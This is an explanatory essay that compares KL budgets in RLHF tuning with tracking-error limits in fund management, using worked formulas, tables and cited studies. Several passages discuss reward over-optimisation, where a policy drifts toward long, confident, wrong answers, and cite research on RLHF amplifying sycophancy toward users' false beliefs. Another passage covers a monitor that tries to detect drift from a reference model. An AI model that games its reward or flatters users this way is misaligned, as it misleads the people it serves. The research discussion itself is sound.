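# How far a tuned policy should stray from its reference: what tracking-error limits in portfolio management teach about KL budgets

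## Benchmarks and reference policies: the two problems side by side

Developers of large language models often finish training by raising the model's score on a computable measure of answer quality while keeping the model close to an earlier version of itself. Fund managers who work for pension funds and other institutions similarly choose stocks for their forecast returns while keeping the portfolio close to a published index. Both must decide how far to move from their reference. For language models, the usual measure of distance is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as one probability distribution departs from another. For funds, it is tracking error, the standard deviation of the difference between the fund's return and the index's return. Investors have used explicit tracking-error limits for decades, so developers can compare their own practices with those of investors.

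### Tuning a language model on human comparisons

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, this mapping from prompts to probabilities is called a policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers first teach the model to follow instructions by having it imitate example answers. They then ask people which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, and fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model.

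The reward model gives each response a single score, r. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

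This score is a proxy reward. The true reward, which developers seldom observe, is how good the response is by the standard they care about. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists sources of error that include a reward model that cannot represent people's preferences and one that fits its limited sample too closely. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) demonstrated the second in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* by training ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and having them score the same responses. On a scale from 1 to 20, the ten scores for a typical response had a standard deviation of about two points, though the models agreed more on which of two responses was better.

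An optimiser pushes towards whatever scores well, even when the score is wrong. This can lead to over-optimisation, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies Lambert's book describes the familiar symptom of long, confident answers that earn high scores without being more helpful.

The common safeguard is a penalty on distance from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this last step. Write π(y) for the probability that the tuned policy gives to response y, and π₀(y) for the reference policy's probability. For a given prompt, the developers

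maximise  E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),  where KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ln(π(y) / π₀(y))]

and both averages run over responses that the tuned policy produces. A response that the tuned policy gives twice as often as the reference did enters the second average as ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the nat being the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural. To estimate the figure, as Lambert explains, developers sample responses from the tuned model, compute each one's log-probability under both models and subtract. The coefficient β sets the price of distance.

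The problem has an exact solution:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. We call the distribution on the right the tilted reference. The objective can then be rewritten as β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence from π to the tilted reference. The first term does not depend on π, and KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is the tilted reference. This policy stays close to π₀ when β is large and concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses as β shrinks.

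Suppose a user asks why a loaf did not rise, and the model has three possible answers. Answer A is vague, and the reward model gives it a proxy reward of 0. Answer B names the most likely cause and a way to test for it, and gets 1. Answer C is long, confident and wrong, and gets 2. Only B is useful, so its true reward is 1, while A and C each have a true reward of 0. These rewards are invented, and the rest is calculated from the formula.

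| β | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 1.03 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 1.35 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.76 | 0.16 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table. The true reward improves a little at first, because the score correctly ranks B above A, and then drops below its starting point as the policy shifts toward C.

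### Managing a fund against an index

A benchmark is a published portfolio, usually a market index, against which a client measures a fund. CFA Institute's *Analysis of Active Portfolio Management* gives two reasons for measuring funds this way. The client has delegated the work and needs a way to judge the manager. The client also could have bought a cheap index fund instead, so the manager has to improve on that alternative.

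The manager controls the active weights, x, which are the fund's weight in each stock minus the benchmark's. They sum to zero because holding more than the benchmark weight in one stock means holding less in others. The manager also forecasts each stock's alpha, its return beyond what its exposure to the benchmark explains. If α is the vector of these alphas, the fund's expected return above the benchmark is α · x, the sum of each alpha times its active weight. Tracking error is the square root of xᵀΣx, where Σ is the covariance matrix of stock returns, which records how much each stock varies and how far the stocks move together. *Multi-Period Trading via Convex Optimization* (2017), among others, calls tracking error "active risk".

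*The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) states the manager's problem in its usual form:

maximise  α · x − (γ / 2) · xᵀΣx

The coefficient γ is the client's risk aversion, or how heavily the client penalizes active variance. Without limits on particular holdings, each stock's alpha at the optimum equals γ times its covariance with the active position, up to a constant common to all stocks. The manager buys more of a stock until the penalty for the extra risk equals the extra return.

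Suppose an index holds three stocks in equal parts, with alphas of −2%, 0% and +2% a year. Each stock has a volatility of 20% a year, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. With γ at 20, the best move is to shift 5% of the portfolio from the first stock to the third. The expected gain is 0.2 percentage points a year, and the tracking error is 1%. Dividing the gain by the tracking error gives an information ratio of 0.2, the standard measure of a manager's skill relative to a benchmark. If γ falls to 10, the shift doubles to 10% of the portfolio, the expected gain to 0.4 percentage points and the tracking error to 2%, so the information ratio stays at 0.2. *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach* (Alankar, Maymin and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the best tracking error is the information ratio divided by risk aversion, γ.

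An information ratio of 0.2 is a modest edge. If returns are normally distributed, this fund trails its index in about 42 years out of 100, even though its forecasts are correct on average.

Norway's finance ministry, for example, caps the expected tracking error of the country's sovereign wealth fund at 1.25 percentage points, according to *Risk management*, a page from NBIM, the arm of the central bank that runs the fund. NBIM explains that the fund's return should differ from its benchmark's by more than 1.25 points in only one year out of three. At the end of 2025, the fund's expected tracking error was 0.4 percentage points.

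### A penalty and a limit are two forms of one problem

Both objectives above subtract a penalty, whereas the ministry's rule seeks the best return within a fixed limit. In *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy*, Boyd, Johansson and colleagues (2024) explain that varying the penalty weight γ from zero to infinity traces a curve of best trade-offs between return and risk, and that varying a risk limit traces the same curve. They find the limit easier to interpret because it is a level of risk, whereas a value of γ means little by itself.

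The same holds for language models. In the bread example, a developer who maximises proxy reward within a KL budget of 0.32 nats gets the policy that β = 1 produces. At that point, β is also the rate at which proxy reward rises with the budget, so a small increase in the budget adds about one unit of proxy reward per nat. For the fund, γ is likewise the rate at which return rises with half the squared tracking error.

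The equivalence has practical limits, because a given β corresponds to a given amount of KL only for a particular reward model on a particular scale. If every reward in the example is doubled and β stays at 1, the policy moves 0.92 nats from the reference instead of 0.32. Someone who wants to compare runs or justify a number to others is better off stating a budget in nats. The first team to apply RLHF to language models did roughly that. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10* that they picked a target KL and had a controller adjust β by at most 2% after each update, raising it when the policy had moved too far and lowering it when the policy had not moved far enough. Runs with different random seeds then ended up using the same budget. Later teams mostly went back to a small fixed β, and several recent recipes have no KL penalty.

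That controller also used the budget as a target, but a limit doesn't have to be reached. The Norwegian fund uses about a third of its allowance, and the unused part isn't considered a waste.

### Term against term

The pairing below is an original one, built from the definitions above.

| Fund and benchmark | Model and reference policy | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark weights | Reference policy's probabilities | A fund can buy a stock its index leaves out; under a KL penalty, a response with zero reference probability stays at zero |
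| Active weights | Changes in probability | Both sum to zero, but some funds can sell short and no probability can be negative |
| Alpha | Proxy reward | Alpha comes in percent per year; the reward's scale is arbitrary |
| Realised return above the benchmark | True reward | Markets reveal the first every day; developers seldom see the second |
| Half the squared tracking error | KL divergence | Close in form only for small moves |
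| Σ, covariance of stock returns | Reference probabilities, which set the KL cost of each change | Σ records how stocks move together; KL has no such term |
| Risk aversion γ | Penalty coefficient β | β depends on the reward's scale |
| Tracking-error limit | KL budget | Percent per year against nats |
| Information ratio | No standard counterpart | |

The fifth row makes a conversion possible because, for small moves, KL divergence is approximately half a weighted sum of squared changes in probability, which has the same algebraic form as the fund's penalty.

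The row for Σ doesn't show the largest difference between the two problems, which is that tracking error is bad for the client in itself, while KL divergence is not in itself bad for a chatbot's user. The client in the three-stock example lives through those 42 bad years even if the alphas are perfect, because stock returns vary. But if the proxy reward were exactly right and covered everything that mattered, a model ten nats from its reference would be a better model. Distance is dangerous for a language model because of error in the reward, which corresponds to error in the alphas in finance. Both fields can describe such errors with a second covariance matrix, Ω, which appears in neither of the basic objectives. Confusing Σ with Ω is the easiest way to draw a wrong lesson from finance, partly because Banerjee and colleagues write Σ for what is here Ω.

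Few authors have made the connection explicitly. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) come closest in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. They favour responses with a high ratio of estimated reward to the variance of that estimate, and liken this to the Sharpe ratio, a portfolio's return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. The comparison is loose because their ratio divides by variance instead of standard deviation. It more closely resembles the active weight that Treynor and Black derived in 1973, which is alpha divided by variance. Alankar and colleagues start their model from that weight.

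Elsewhere the overlap is mostly in vocabulary. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to tune on comparisons without a separate reward model, ranks training methods by their "frontier" of reward against KL, much as an analyst ranks portfolios by return against risk. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains RLHF to economists and compares the penalty weight to the parameter in logit choice models that controls how strongly choices concentrate on the best option. Lambert uses the phrase "KL budget".

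### Why stay near the reference at all

People who defend the KL penalty defend it for several reasons, and the reasons do not all point to the same number.

The reason most often given for the KL penalty is error in the reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained, where its scores have some support in data. On this view, a better reward model justifies a larger budget. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) accepts the point but calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge". The penalty limits the damage a bad proxy can do but doesn't improve the proxy. In the bread example, every policy in the table optimizes the same wrong score, and a smaller budget only limits how far that optimization goes.

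A second reason is that tuning can erode abilities the reward does not measure. A model tuned to be agreeable in conversation may get worse at translation, and a reward model trained on conversations will not detect it. Lambert reports work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which KL divergence between the original and the tuned model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the model forgot of its old tasks. This is strong evidence that distance matters, but they measured KL in the other direction, averaging over the original model's responses, so the result does not directly apply to the quantity that the standard penalty controls. The penalty is also not clearly the best remedy. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tried three penalty strengths and found that a larger penalty prevented only part of the loss, while averaging the weights of the models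 before and after tuning gave a much better trade-off. Developers who set a budget for this reason should base it on which abilities they want to keep, and they would still need one if the reward were flawless on its own task.

Algorithms also restrict how far the policy moves in one step, because large updates can make a training run collapse. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) distinguishes this control, which measures distance from the policy at the latest update, from one that measures distance from the starting model. A policy can move far from the starting model in small, safe steps, so concern about stability gives little reason to cap the total distance. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that the penalty preserves variety among responses and keeps the optimisation problem well-posed. A very light penalty might be enough to keep the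 problem well-posed.

A developer who uses one budget for all of these purposes has to set it as tightly as the strictest of them requires, which lowers the reward. Finance has had the same problem. In *Portfolio Optimization with Tracking-Error Constraints*, Jorion (2003) objected that a manager who faces only a tracking-error limit ignores the portfolio's total risk, and advised clients to concentrate on controlling total risk instead. Alankar and colleagues, who work for an asset manager that sells the kind of strategies they recommend, propose that a fund's board first decide the largest loss it could bear before it felt forced to act, then choose the benchmark, and use whatever room for loss remains as the tracking-error budget. They say that funds that cap each asset class separately allow perhaps 0.5% to 1.5% of tracking error in each, while funds that give the chief investment officer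 one budget for the whole portfolio allow perhaps 3% to 5%.

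## Converting a tracking-error budget into a KL budget

For small moves, KL divergence matches half a fund's squared tracking error. The algebra behind this match gives a counterpart to tracking error for policies, a formula for how far a given β will move the policy, and a scale for comparing tuning methods. Each step is standard mathematics, but the comparison with the fund manager's problem is original.

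### A counterpart to tracking error

Write the tuned policy as the reference policy with every probability scaled up or down:

π(y) = π₀(y) · (1 + a(y))

Here a(y) is the relative change in the probability of response y, so a response with a(y) = 0.1 is 10% more likely under the tuned policy than under the reference. Each policy's probabilities add up to one, so a(y) averages zero over responses drawn from the reference policy. These relative changes correspond to a fund's active weights.

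With this substitution, KL becomes the average of (1 + a) · ln(1 + a) over the reference policy's responses. When a is small, that expression is close to a + a²/2. The a averages to zero, which leaves

KL ≈ ½ · E₀[a²]

where E₀ is the average over the reference policy's responses. Because a has a mean of zero, the average of a² is its variance. Doubling KL and taking the square root therefore gives, approximately, the standard deviation of the relative changes:

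t = √(2 · KL)

Tracking error is also a standard deviation, and the manager's objective penalises half its square. In the model's problem, t takes its place.

The gain in expected reward is the average of a · r over the reference policy's responses, which equals the covariance of a with r. Let σ be the standard deviation of the proxy reward over the reference policy's responses to a prompt. Because a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, the gain for a small move is at most σ · t. A policy reaches this maximum when the relative change in each response's probability is proportional to its reward minus the average reward.

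The developers' objective is now σt − (β/2)t², which is largest at t = σ/β. The fund's problem has the same solution:

| | Fund | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reference | Tracking error | t = √(2 · KL) |
| Best gain at that distance | Information ratio × tracking error | σ × t |
| Penalty | (γ/2) × tracking error² | (β/2) × t² |
| Best distance | Information ratio / γ | σ / β |

So β is the developers' risk aversion, and σ plays the role of the information ratio. But σ is only a predicted information ratio, because a reward model that spreads its scores widely has a large σ even if the scores are wrong.

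The bread example from the previous section, where σ is 0.78, gives a sense of how accurate the approximation is. At β = 2, the rule predicts a t of 0.39, or 0.076 nats, and the exact figure is 0.084. At β = 0.5, it predicts 1.22 nats and the exact figure is 0.92. The rule overshoots at β = 0.5 because the policy's divergence approaches a limit of 1.61 nats, the divergence of a policy that always gives answer C.

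Lam (2013) derived the correction in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* while studying how wrong a forecast, such as the waiting time of the hundredth customer in a queue, could be if the true probabilities lay within a given KL divergence of the assumed ones. Finding the worst case is the same calculation as finding the best policy within a KL budget. Lam's leading term is σ · √(2 · KL), as above. The next term is KL times one third of the reward's third central moment divided by its variance. It is positive when high rewards form the longer tail and negative when low rewards do. In the bread example at β = 2, the leading term alone gives a gain of 0.319, the correction raises it to 0.332, and the true gain is 0.328.

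The leading term doesn't depend on choosing KL. *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that, under any smooth φ-divergence (a family of distance measures that includes KL), small changes in the probabilities shift the expected cost in proportion to the cost's standard deviation. The measures give different results only as the changes grow larger.

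No calculation can convert Norway's tracking-error limit of 1.25 percentage points into nats, because tracking error is measured in percent per year and t is a pure number. But the share of a limit that is used can be compared. The Norwegian fund was using about a third of its allowed tracking error, and a policy that used a third of its allowed t would use about a tenth of its allowed nats, because KL grows with the square of t. For the same reason, a policy that has used a quarter of its nats can already have made half the gain that the full budget permits.

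### Exact figures when rewards follow a normal distribution

The approximation becomes exact, however far the policy moves, if the reference policy's rewards follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Tilting a normal distribution of rewards by exp(r/β), as the best policy does, shifts the mean up by σ²/β and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same spread is the squared shift divided by 2σ², so

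KL = σ² / (2β²)  and  gain = σ²/β = σ · t

Lam's series for the KL of the tilted distribution gives the same result. Its first term is σ²/(2β²), and every later term is zero for a normal distribution because it involves skewness or a higher cumulant.

If σ = 1 and β = 0.5, then t = 2, the policy moves 2 nats from the reference, and the expected reward rises by 2. Only 2.3% of reference responses score as high as the average tuned response, so 2 nats is a large change in behaviour even if the number sounds small.

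Rewards may not be normally distributed, so developers should check by sampling responses to individual prompts and plotting their scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports a similar check on 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. Scores from the reward model Starling 7B-alpha looked roughly normal, with a somewhat longer tail on the low side. However, the sample pooled texts with many different openings, and the formula requires the distribution within each prompt.

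The product σt is also an upper bound on any policy's gain at a given KL, provided the reward's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Mroueh (2024) proved this in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* and pointed out that a better training algorithm cannot exceed the bound. With somewhat heavier tails, the bound gains a term proportional to KL. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy enough tails, a policy can reach any expected reward at almost no KL.

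### A fixed β does not fix a budget

As the bread example showed, doubling every reward moves the policy further from its reference even if β stays the same. When rewards are normally distributed, doubling their standard deviation σ exactly quadruples the distance. At β = 0.5, raising σ from 1 to 2 increases the distance from 2 nats to 8.

This can easily happen by accident, because the gaps between scores widen, and σ rises, when the comparisons are cleaner or the reward model fits its data more closely. The developers may want wider gaps to move the policy further, but with β fixed the policy moves further whether or not they want it to, even when overfitting caused the wider gaps.

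*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) shows the effect in experiments comparing raw rewards with rewards passed through a function that flattens out at high scores. To compare policies at equal KL, the researchers had to use a smaller penalty for the flattened rewards, because a policy stops moving away from its reference once the reward levels off. They found suitable penalties by trial and rules of thumb.

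Moving the reference during training has a similar effect. Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the latest tuned policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, k complete rounds at the same β lead to the same policy as one round at β/k. With normally distributed rewards, σ = 1 and β = 0.5, each of two rounds moves the policy 2 nats from that round's reference. The policy ends up 8 nats from where it started, not 4, because here it is t that adds across rounds, from 2 to 4. In the paper's experiments, resets and a lower β produced matching proxy rewards, but resets produced higher true rewards, which the theory does not explain.

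Developers who start from a budget can turn the formula around. To spend K nats on a prompt, they need

β = σ / √(2K)

With σ = 1, KL budgets of 0.5, 2 and 8 nats correspond to β values of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Setting β this way requires only an estimate of σ from the reference policy's responses before training. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes the same relation between β and KL in its derivation, and observes that developers usually choose β by rule of thumb or by searching over values.

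The formula still gives only a starting value. It describes the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion, and real runs often stop earlier. It also applies to one prompt at a time. If β is 0.5, and σ is 0.5 on half of the prompts and 1.5 on the rest, the KL is 0.5 nats on the first half and 4.5 on the second, for an average of 2.5. Putting the average σ of 1 into the formula would give 2 instead.

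### The budget that best-of-n uses

Best-of-n sampling raises reward without any training. Developers draw n responses from the reference policy, score them, and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. This procedure defines a new policy with a KL divergence from the reference, even though nobody sets a β.

To find it, rank all possible responses by reward and let u be a response's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws is n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as a single draw to land at position u. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the winning responses gives

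KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this widely quoted formula is an upper bound, which many earlier papers had wrongly treated as exact. The formula assumes that the n draws are all different. In the bread example, with only three possible answers, best-of-4 uses 0.56 nats where the formula gives 0.64. Best-of-64 almost always returns answer C and uses 1.61 nats where the formula gives 3.17. The formula works well for long responses, which rarely repeat. The paper proves that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the likeliest response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error for n = 64 is below 0.01 nats.

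The next table assumes no repeats and normally distributed rewards with σ = 1. In that case, t is also the largest gain any policy could make with the same KL.

| n | KL (nats) | t, the largest possible gain | Gain from best-of-n | β that uses the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.52 | 2.34 | 0.40 |

Best-of-n achieves more than 90% of the possible gain at each of these sizes. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) came closer to the maximum by drawing n from a Poisson distribution. When rewards are uniformly distributed between two values, their method uses at most 0.007 nats more KL than the best policy with the same expected reward.

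The table also shows where moves stop being small. By Mroueh's bounds, the standard deviation of a is 1.13 at n = 4, almost the same as t. At n = 16 it is 2.7, well above t, which is 1.9. The gain still tracks t here because the rewards are normal, but a can no longer be read as a small adjustment, since best-of-16 makes the very best responses 16 times as likely as before.

The same square-root relationship appeared in early RLHF experiments. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that reward rose roughly linearly with √KL during training. It explained this with a small-change expansion like the one above, and suggested that most of the training had stayed in the range where that expansion holds. The straight line isn't enough to support that suggestion, because normally distributed rewards produce the same line at any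 distance from the reference.

Later that year, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also found that proxy rewards grew roughly in line with √KL at larger distances. They tested best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The true reward behaved differently, as the next section explains. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and concluded that KL is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimise.

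The covariance formula accounts for this kind of gap. For small moves, the gain equals σ · t times the correlation between a and the reward. Some changes to a policy, such as a drift in phrasing that doesn't affect the reward model's score, lower this correlation because they add to KL without raising reward. If the correlation falls from 1 to 0.5, the policy needs twice the t, and therefore four times the KL in nats, for the same gain. Fund analysts measure a similar loss with the transfer coefficient, which is the correlation between a manager's forecasts and the positions taken, both adjusted for risk.

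### Where the match fails

Tracking error depends partly on how closely the returns of two holdings move together. In the three-stock example, moving 5% of the fund from one stock to another gave a tracking error of 1% a year. If the two stocks had a correlation of 0.99 instead of 0.5, the tracking error would be only 0.14%, because swapping one for the other would hardly change the fund's returns.

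KL doesn't account for how similar two answers are. Suppose a reference policy answers a question in two ways that differ only in word order, each half the time. A tuned policy that always picks the same one is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference, although no user would notice a difference. Changes like this can use up part of the KL budget, and the KL figure doesn't show how much.

How much of the KL budget a given change uses depends only on the reference probabilities. Raising a response from 20% to 21%, and shrinking all the others in proportion, uses 0.0003 nats. Raising one from 1% to 2% uses 0.0039, about 13 times as much. That amount is the same whether the rarer response is a helpful joke or instructions for making a poison. Banerjee and colleagues show more generally that, for small moves, several standard ways of keeping a policy near its reference amount to using a weighted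 squared distance, with weights that don't depend on the reward model. A later section covers their proposal for weights that reflect errors in the reward.

In an extreme case, Kwa and colleagues searched for a text that Starling scored highly and found one that Llama 2-chat would almost never write, with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved like Llama 2-chat, would be 13.35 nats from the reference, but its expected reward would rise by less than 0.03. By the normal formula, the same KL could raise expected reward by about five standard deviations.

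A small KL doesn't guarantee harmless changes either. The covariance formula applies to any feature of a response as well as to reward. At large β, the change in how often a policy does something is approximately the covariance between that behaviour and the reward, divided by β. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the formula to study models that agree with a user's false beliefs. If the reference policy's agreeable answers score higher on average than its corrections, even light tuning makes the policy more agreeable. In the paper's experiments, such reward gaps were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every set-up tested. In the bread example, the formula predicts that answer C, which is wrong, will become 13 percentage points more likely at β = 2. The actual rise is 15 points, at a KL of 0.08 nats.

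KL is easier to control than tracking error in one respect, because it doesn't have to be forecast. Fund managers used to compute tracking error after the fact, from past returns, and Jorion describes the later move to forecasting it. A forecast needs an estimate of Σ, which can be badly wrong when markets change. Developers have both models and can sample as many responses as they need, so they can measure KL precisely for any set of prompts, although the result is weak evidence about KL on other prompts.

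### Nats per token, per response and per prompt

A budget in nats means little unless we know whether it applies to each token or to a whole response. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token has a probability given the text before it. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The KL divergence for a whole response is therefore the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the responses that the tuned policy writes.

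All figures so far have been per response. A policy that uses 2 nats on a 200-token response averages 0.01 nats per token, and at that rate a 2,000-token response uses 20 nats. A per-token limit therefore lets total KL grow with length, while a per-response limit allows less KL per token, on average, as responses get longer. Neither suits every case, but a developer who carries a per-token limit from short chats to long reasoning tasks raises the budget per response, perhaps many times over.

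*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the reward arrives once, at the end of the response, and the KL penalty applies at each token. The token penalties add up to β times the KL for the whole response, so the formulas above hold. Some developers penalise the average over tokens instead, which divides the penalty on a 200-token response by 200 at the same β.

The average over several responses also depends on how you compute it. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and a total log-ratio of 1 nat, and another has 1,000 tokens and a total of 20 nats. The average per response is 10.5 nats. Pooling all the tokens gives 0.019 nats per token, while averaging within each response first gives 0.015. A reader given only "KL = 0.015" can't tell whether the policy is close to its reference or about ten nats per response away from it.

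The measured KL also depends on the prompts. Beirami and colleagues distinguish the KL for a single prompt from its average over a set of prompts, and published figures are normally averages. Adding prompts for which the reward model scores responses about equally lowers the average without changing the policy. Units matter too, because software that uses base-2 logarithms reports KL in bits, and 2 nats are 2.9 bits.

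Harris and colleagues make a per-response KL figure concrete by imagining a monitor who reads a model's responses one at a time and tries to tell whether they come from the reference policy. If the monitor accepts a false-alarm rate of 1%, the expected number of responses needed is roughly ln(100), or 4.6, divided by the KL per response. That is about 460 responses at 0.01 nats, about 46 at 0.1 nats, and two or three at 2 nats.

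## What an optimiser does with a noisy signal

The conversion formulas give the most proxy reward a policy can gain at a given distance from its reference. Errors in the reward determine how much of that gain is real. An optimiser chooses responses for their high scores, and some scores are high by mistake, so errors that cancel out across all possible responses don't cancel out across the chosen ones.

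### The winner's curse

Suppose four answers to a question are equally good, each with a true reward of 5. A reward model independently scores each answer either one point too high or one point too low, with equal chance, so its scores are right on average. A developer who keeps the answer with the highest score sees a 6 unless all four errors are negative, which happens one time in 16. The winning score therefore averages 5.875 although the answer is still worth 5, and this bias comes from choosing the highest score.

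Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Khalaf and colleagues point out that best-of-n has the same problem, since each extra draw is another chance to find a response with an inflated score.

When the answers differ in quality, selecting the highest-scoring one also captures some of that difference. If true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent normal error of the same size, the highest-scoring of 16 draws scores about 2.5 points above average, with 1.25 points from quality and 1.25 from error. Gao and colleagues give the general rule that the true gain equals the proxy gain times the ratio of true-reward variance to proxy variance. This ratio is the proxy's reliability, ρ², the squared correlation between proxy and true reward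 over the reference policy's responses.

In the notation of the previous section, the best policy at distance t gains σt in proxy reward and ρ²σt in true reward. With a reliability of one half, a policy 2 nats from its reference gains 2.83 points of proxy reward and 1.41 points of true reward. The noise leads the developers to overestimate the true gain, but it gives them no reason to stop, because both gains grow linearly with t.

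Even with this simple kind of noise, a fund manager has a reason to stop moving further from the benchmark, because the client's penalty for tracking error grows faster than the return. If the manager takes the forecasts at face value when their reliability is one half, the actual return above the benchmark only just offsets that penalty, so the fund is no better than the index by the client's own objective.

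### The charge that optimisers maximise error

Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that this problem explained why many investment firms ignored mean-variance optimisation, the standard method of balancing expected return against variance. He wrote that the method's major fault was its tendency to "maximize the effects of errors in the input assumptions". Without constraints, the method could do worse than putting equal amounts in every asset.

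An optimiser buys most heavily where estimated returns are high, estimated variances are low and estimated correlations are negative, and these are the estimates most likely to be wrong. Suppose two stocks each have a volatility of 20% a year and the client's γ is 20, as in the three-stock example. If the correlation between the stocks is 0.5, an error of one percentage point in the gap between their alphas moves 1.25% of the portfolio from one stock to the other. If the correlation is 0.99, the same error moves 62.5%.

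Errors in Σ matter as well. *Portfolio Construction by Mitigating Error Amplification*, by Zhao, Chakrabarti and Muthuraman, shows that small, unbiased errors in the covariance estimates do serious damage even to portfolios that minimise variance without using return forecasts. This is because the optimiser relies most on the combinations of stocks with the lowest variance, where the relative errors are largest. Developers of language models avoid this part of the problem because they don't have to forecast KL.

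The best-known test of Michaud's charge is *Optimal versus Naive Diversification* (2009), in which DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared 14 optimising models with equal weighting on seven datasets. Several of the models corrected for estimation error, but none of the 14 was consistently better than equal weighting on Sharpe ratio, turnover or certainty-equivalent return (the riskless return a client would accept in exchange for the portfolio). Using figures typical of US stocks, the three researchers estimated that an optimiser working from past returns would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal weighting with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

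An original calculation, using standard algebra and treating Σ as known, shows why the requirement grows with the number of assets. If a manager estimates alphas by averaging T years of past returns, the estimation errors cost the client an expected 1/(2γT) a year for each independent bet, while the true alphas are worth the squared information ratio divided by 2γ. Optimising therefore beats holding the benchmark only if T exceeds the number of independent bets divided by the squared information ratio. The three-stock example allows two independent bets and has an information ratio of 0.2, so the manager would need more than 50 years of returns.

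The investment researcher Mark Kritzman answered Michaud in 2006 in *Are Optimizers Error Maximizers?*, which dismissed the charge as hype. His two examples used eight country indices with nearly identical returns and four indices with very different estimates. The first suggests that large errors in weights might not matter when assets are close substitutes, because a portfolio with the wrong weights can behave much like one with the right weights. The calculation above supports part of this. Weights swing more among close substitutes but each swing matters less, so the loss from estimation error does not depend on correlations. There is still a loss, however, even when assets are close substitutes.

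Michaud (2019) reran Kritzman's examples in a comment. With the eight indices, an optimiser given 60 months of simulated returns achieved an average Sharpe ratio of 0.30, against 0.35 for equal weighting and 0.37 for an optimiser given the true inputs. With the four indices, optimising did about as well as equal weighting. Even perfect inputs would have added only 0.02 to the equal-weighted ratio in the first case, so that result is weaker evidence against optimising than it looks. Michaud also has a commercial interest in the dispute, because he runs New Frontier Advisors, which sells a rival optimiser. A footnote to the comment recommends his method.

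Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) argued in *In Defense of Optimization* that equal weighting seemed to win because earlier studies estimated expected returns from short, recent samples, which often gave implausible figures. Optimised portfolios usually beat equal weighting when they used simple inputs based on longer histories. *Error Maximization*, a book chapter that asks whether critics exaggerate the problem, accepts that adding asset classes usually makes estimation error worse.

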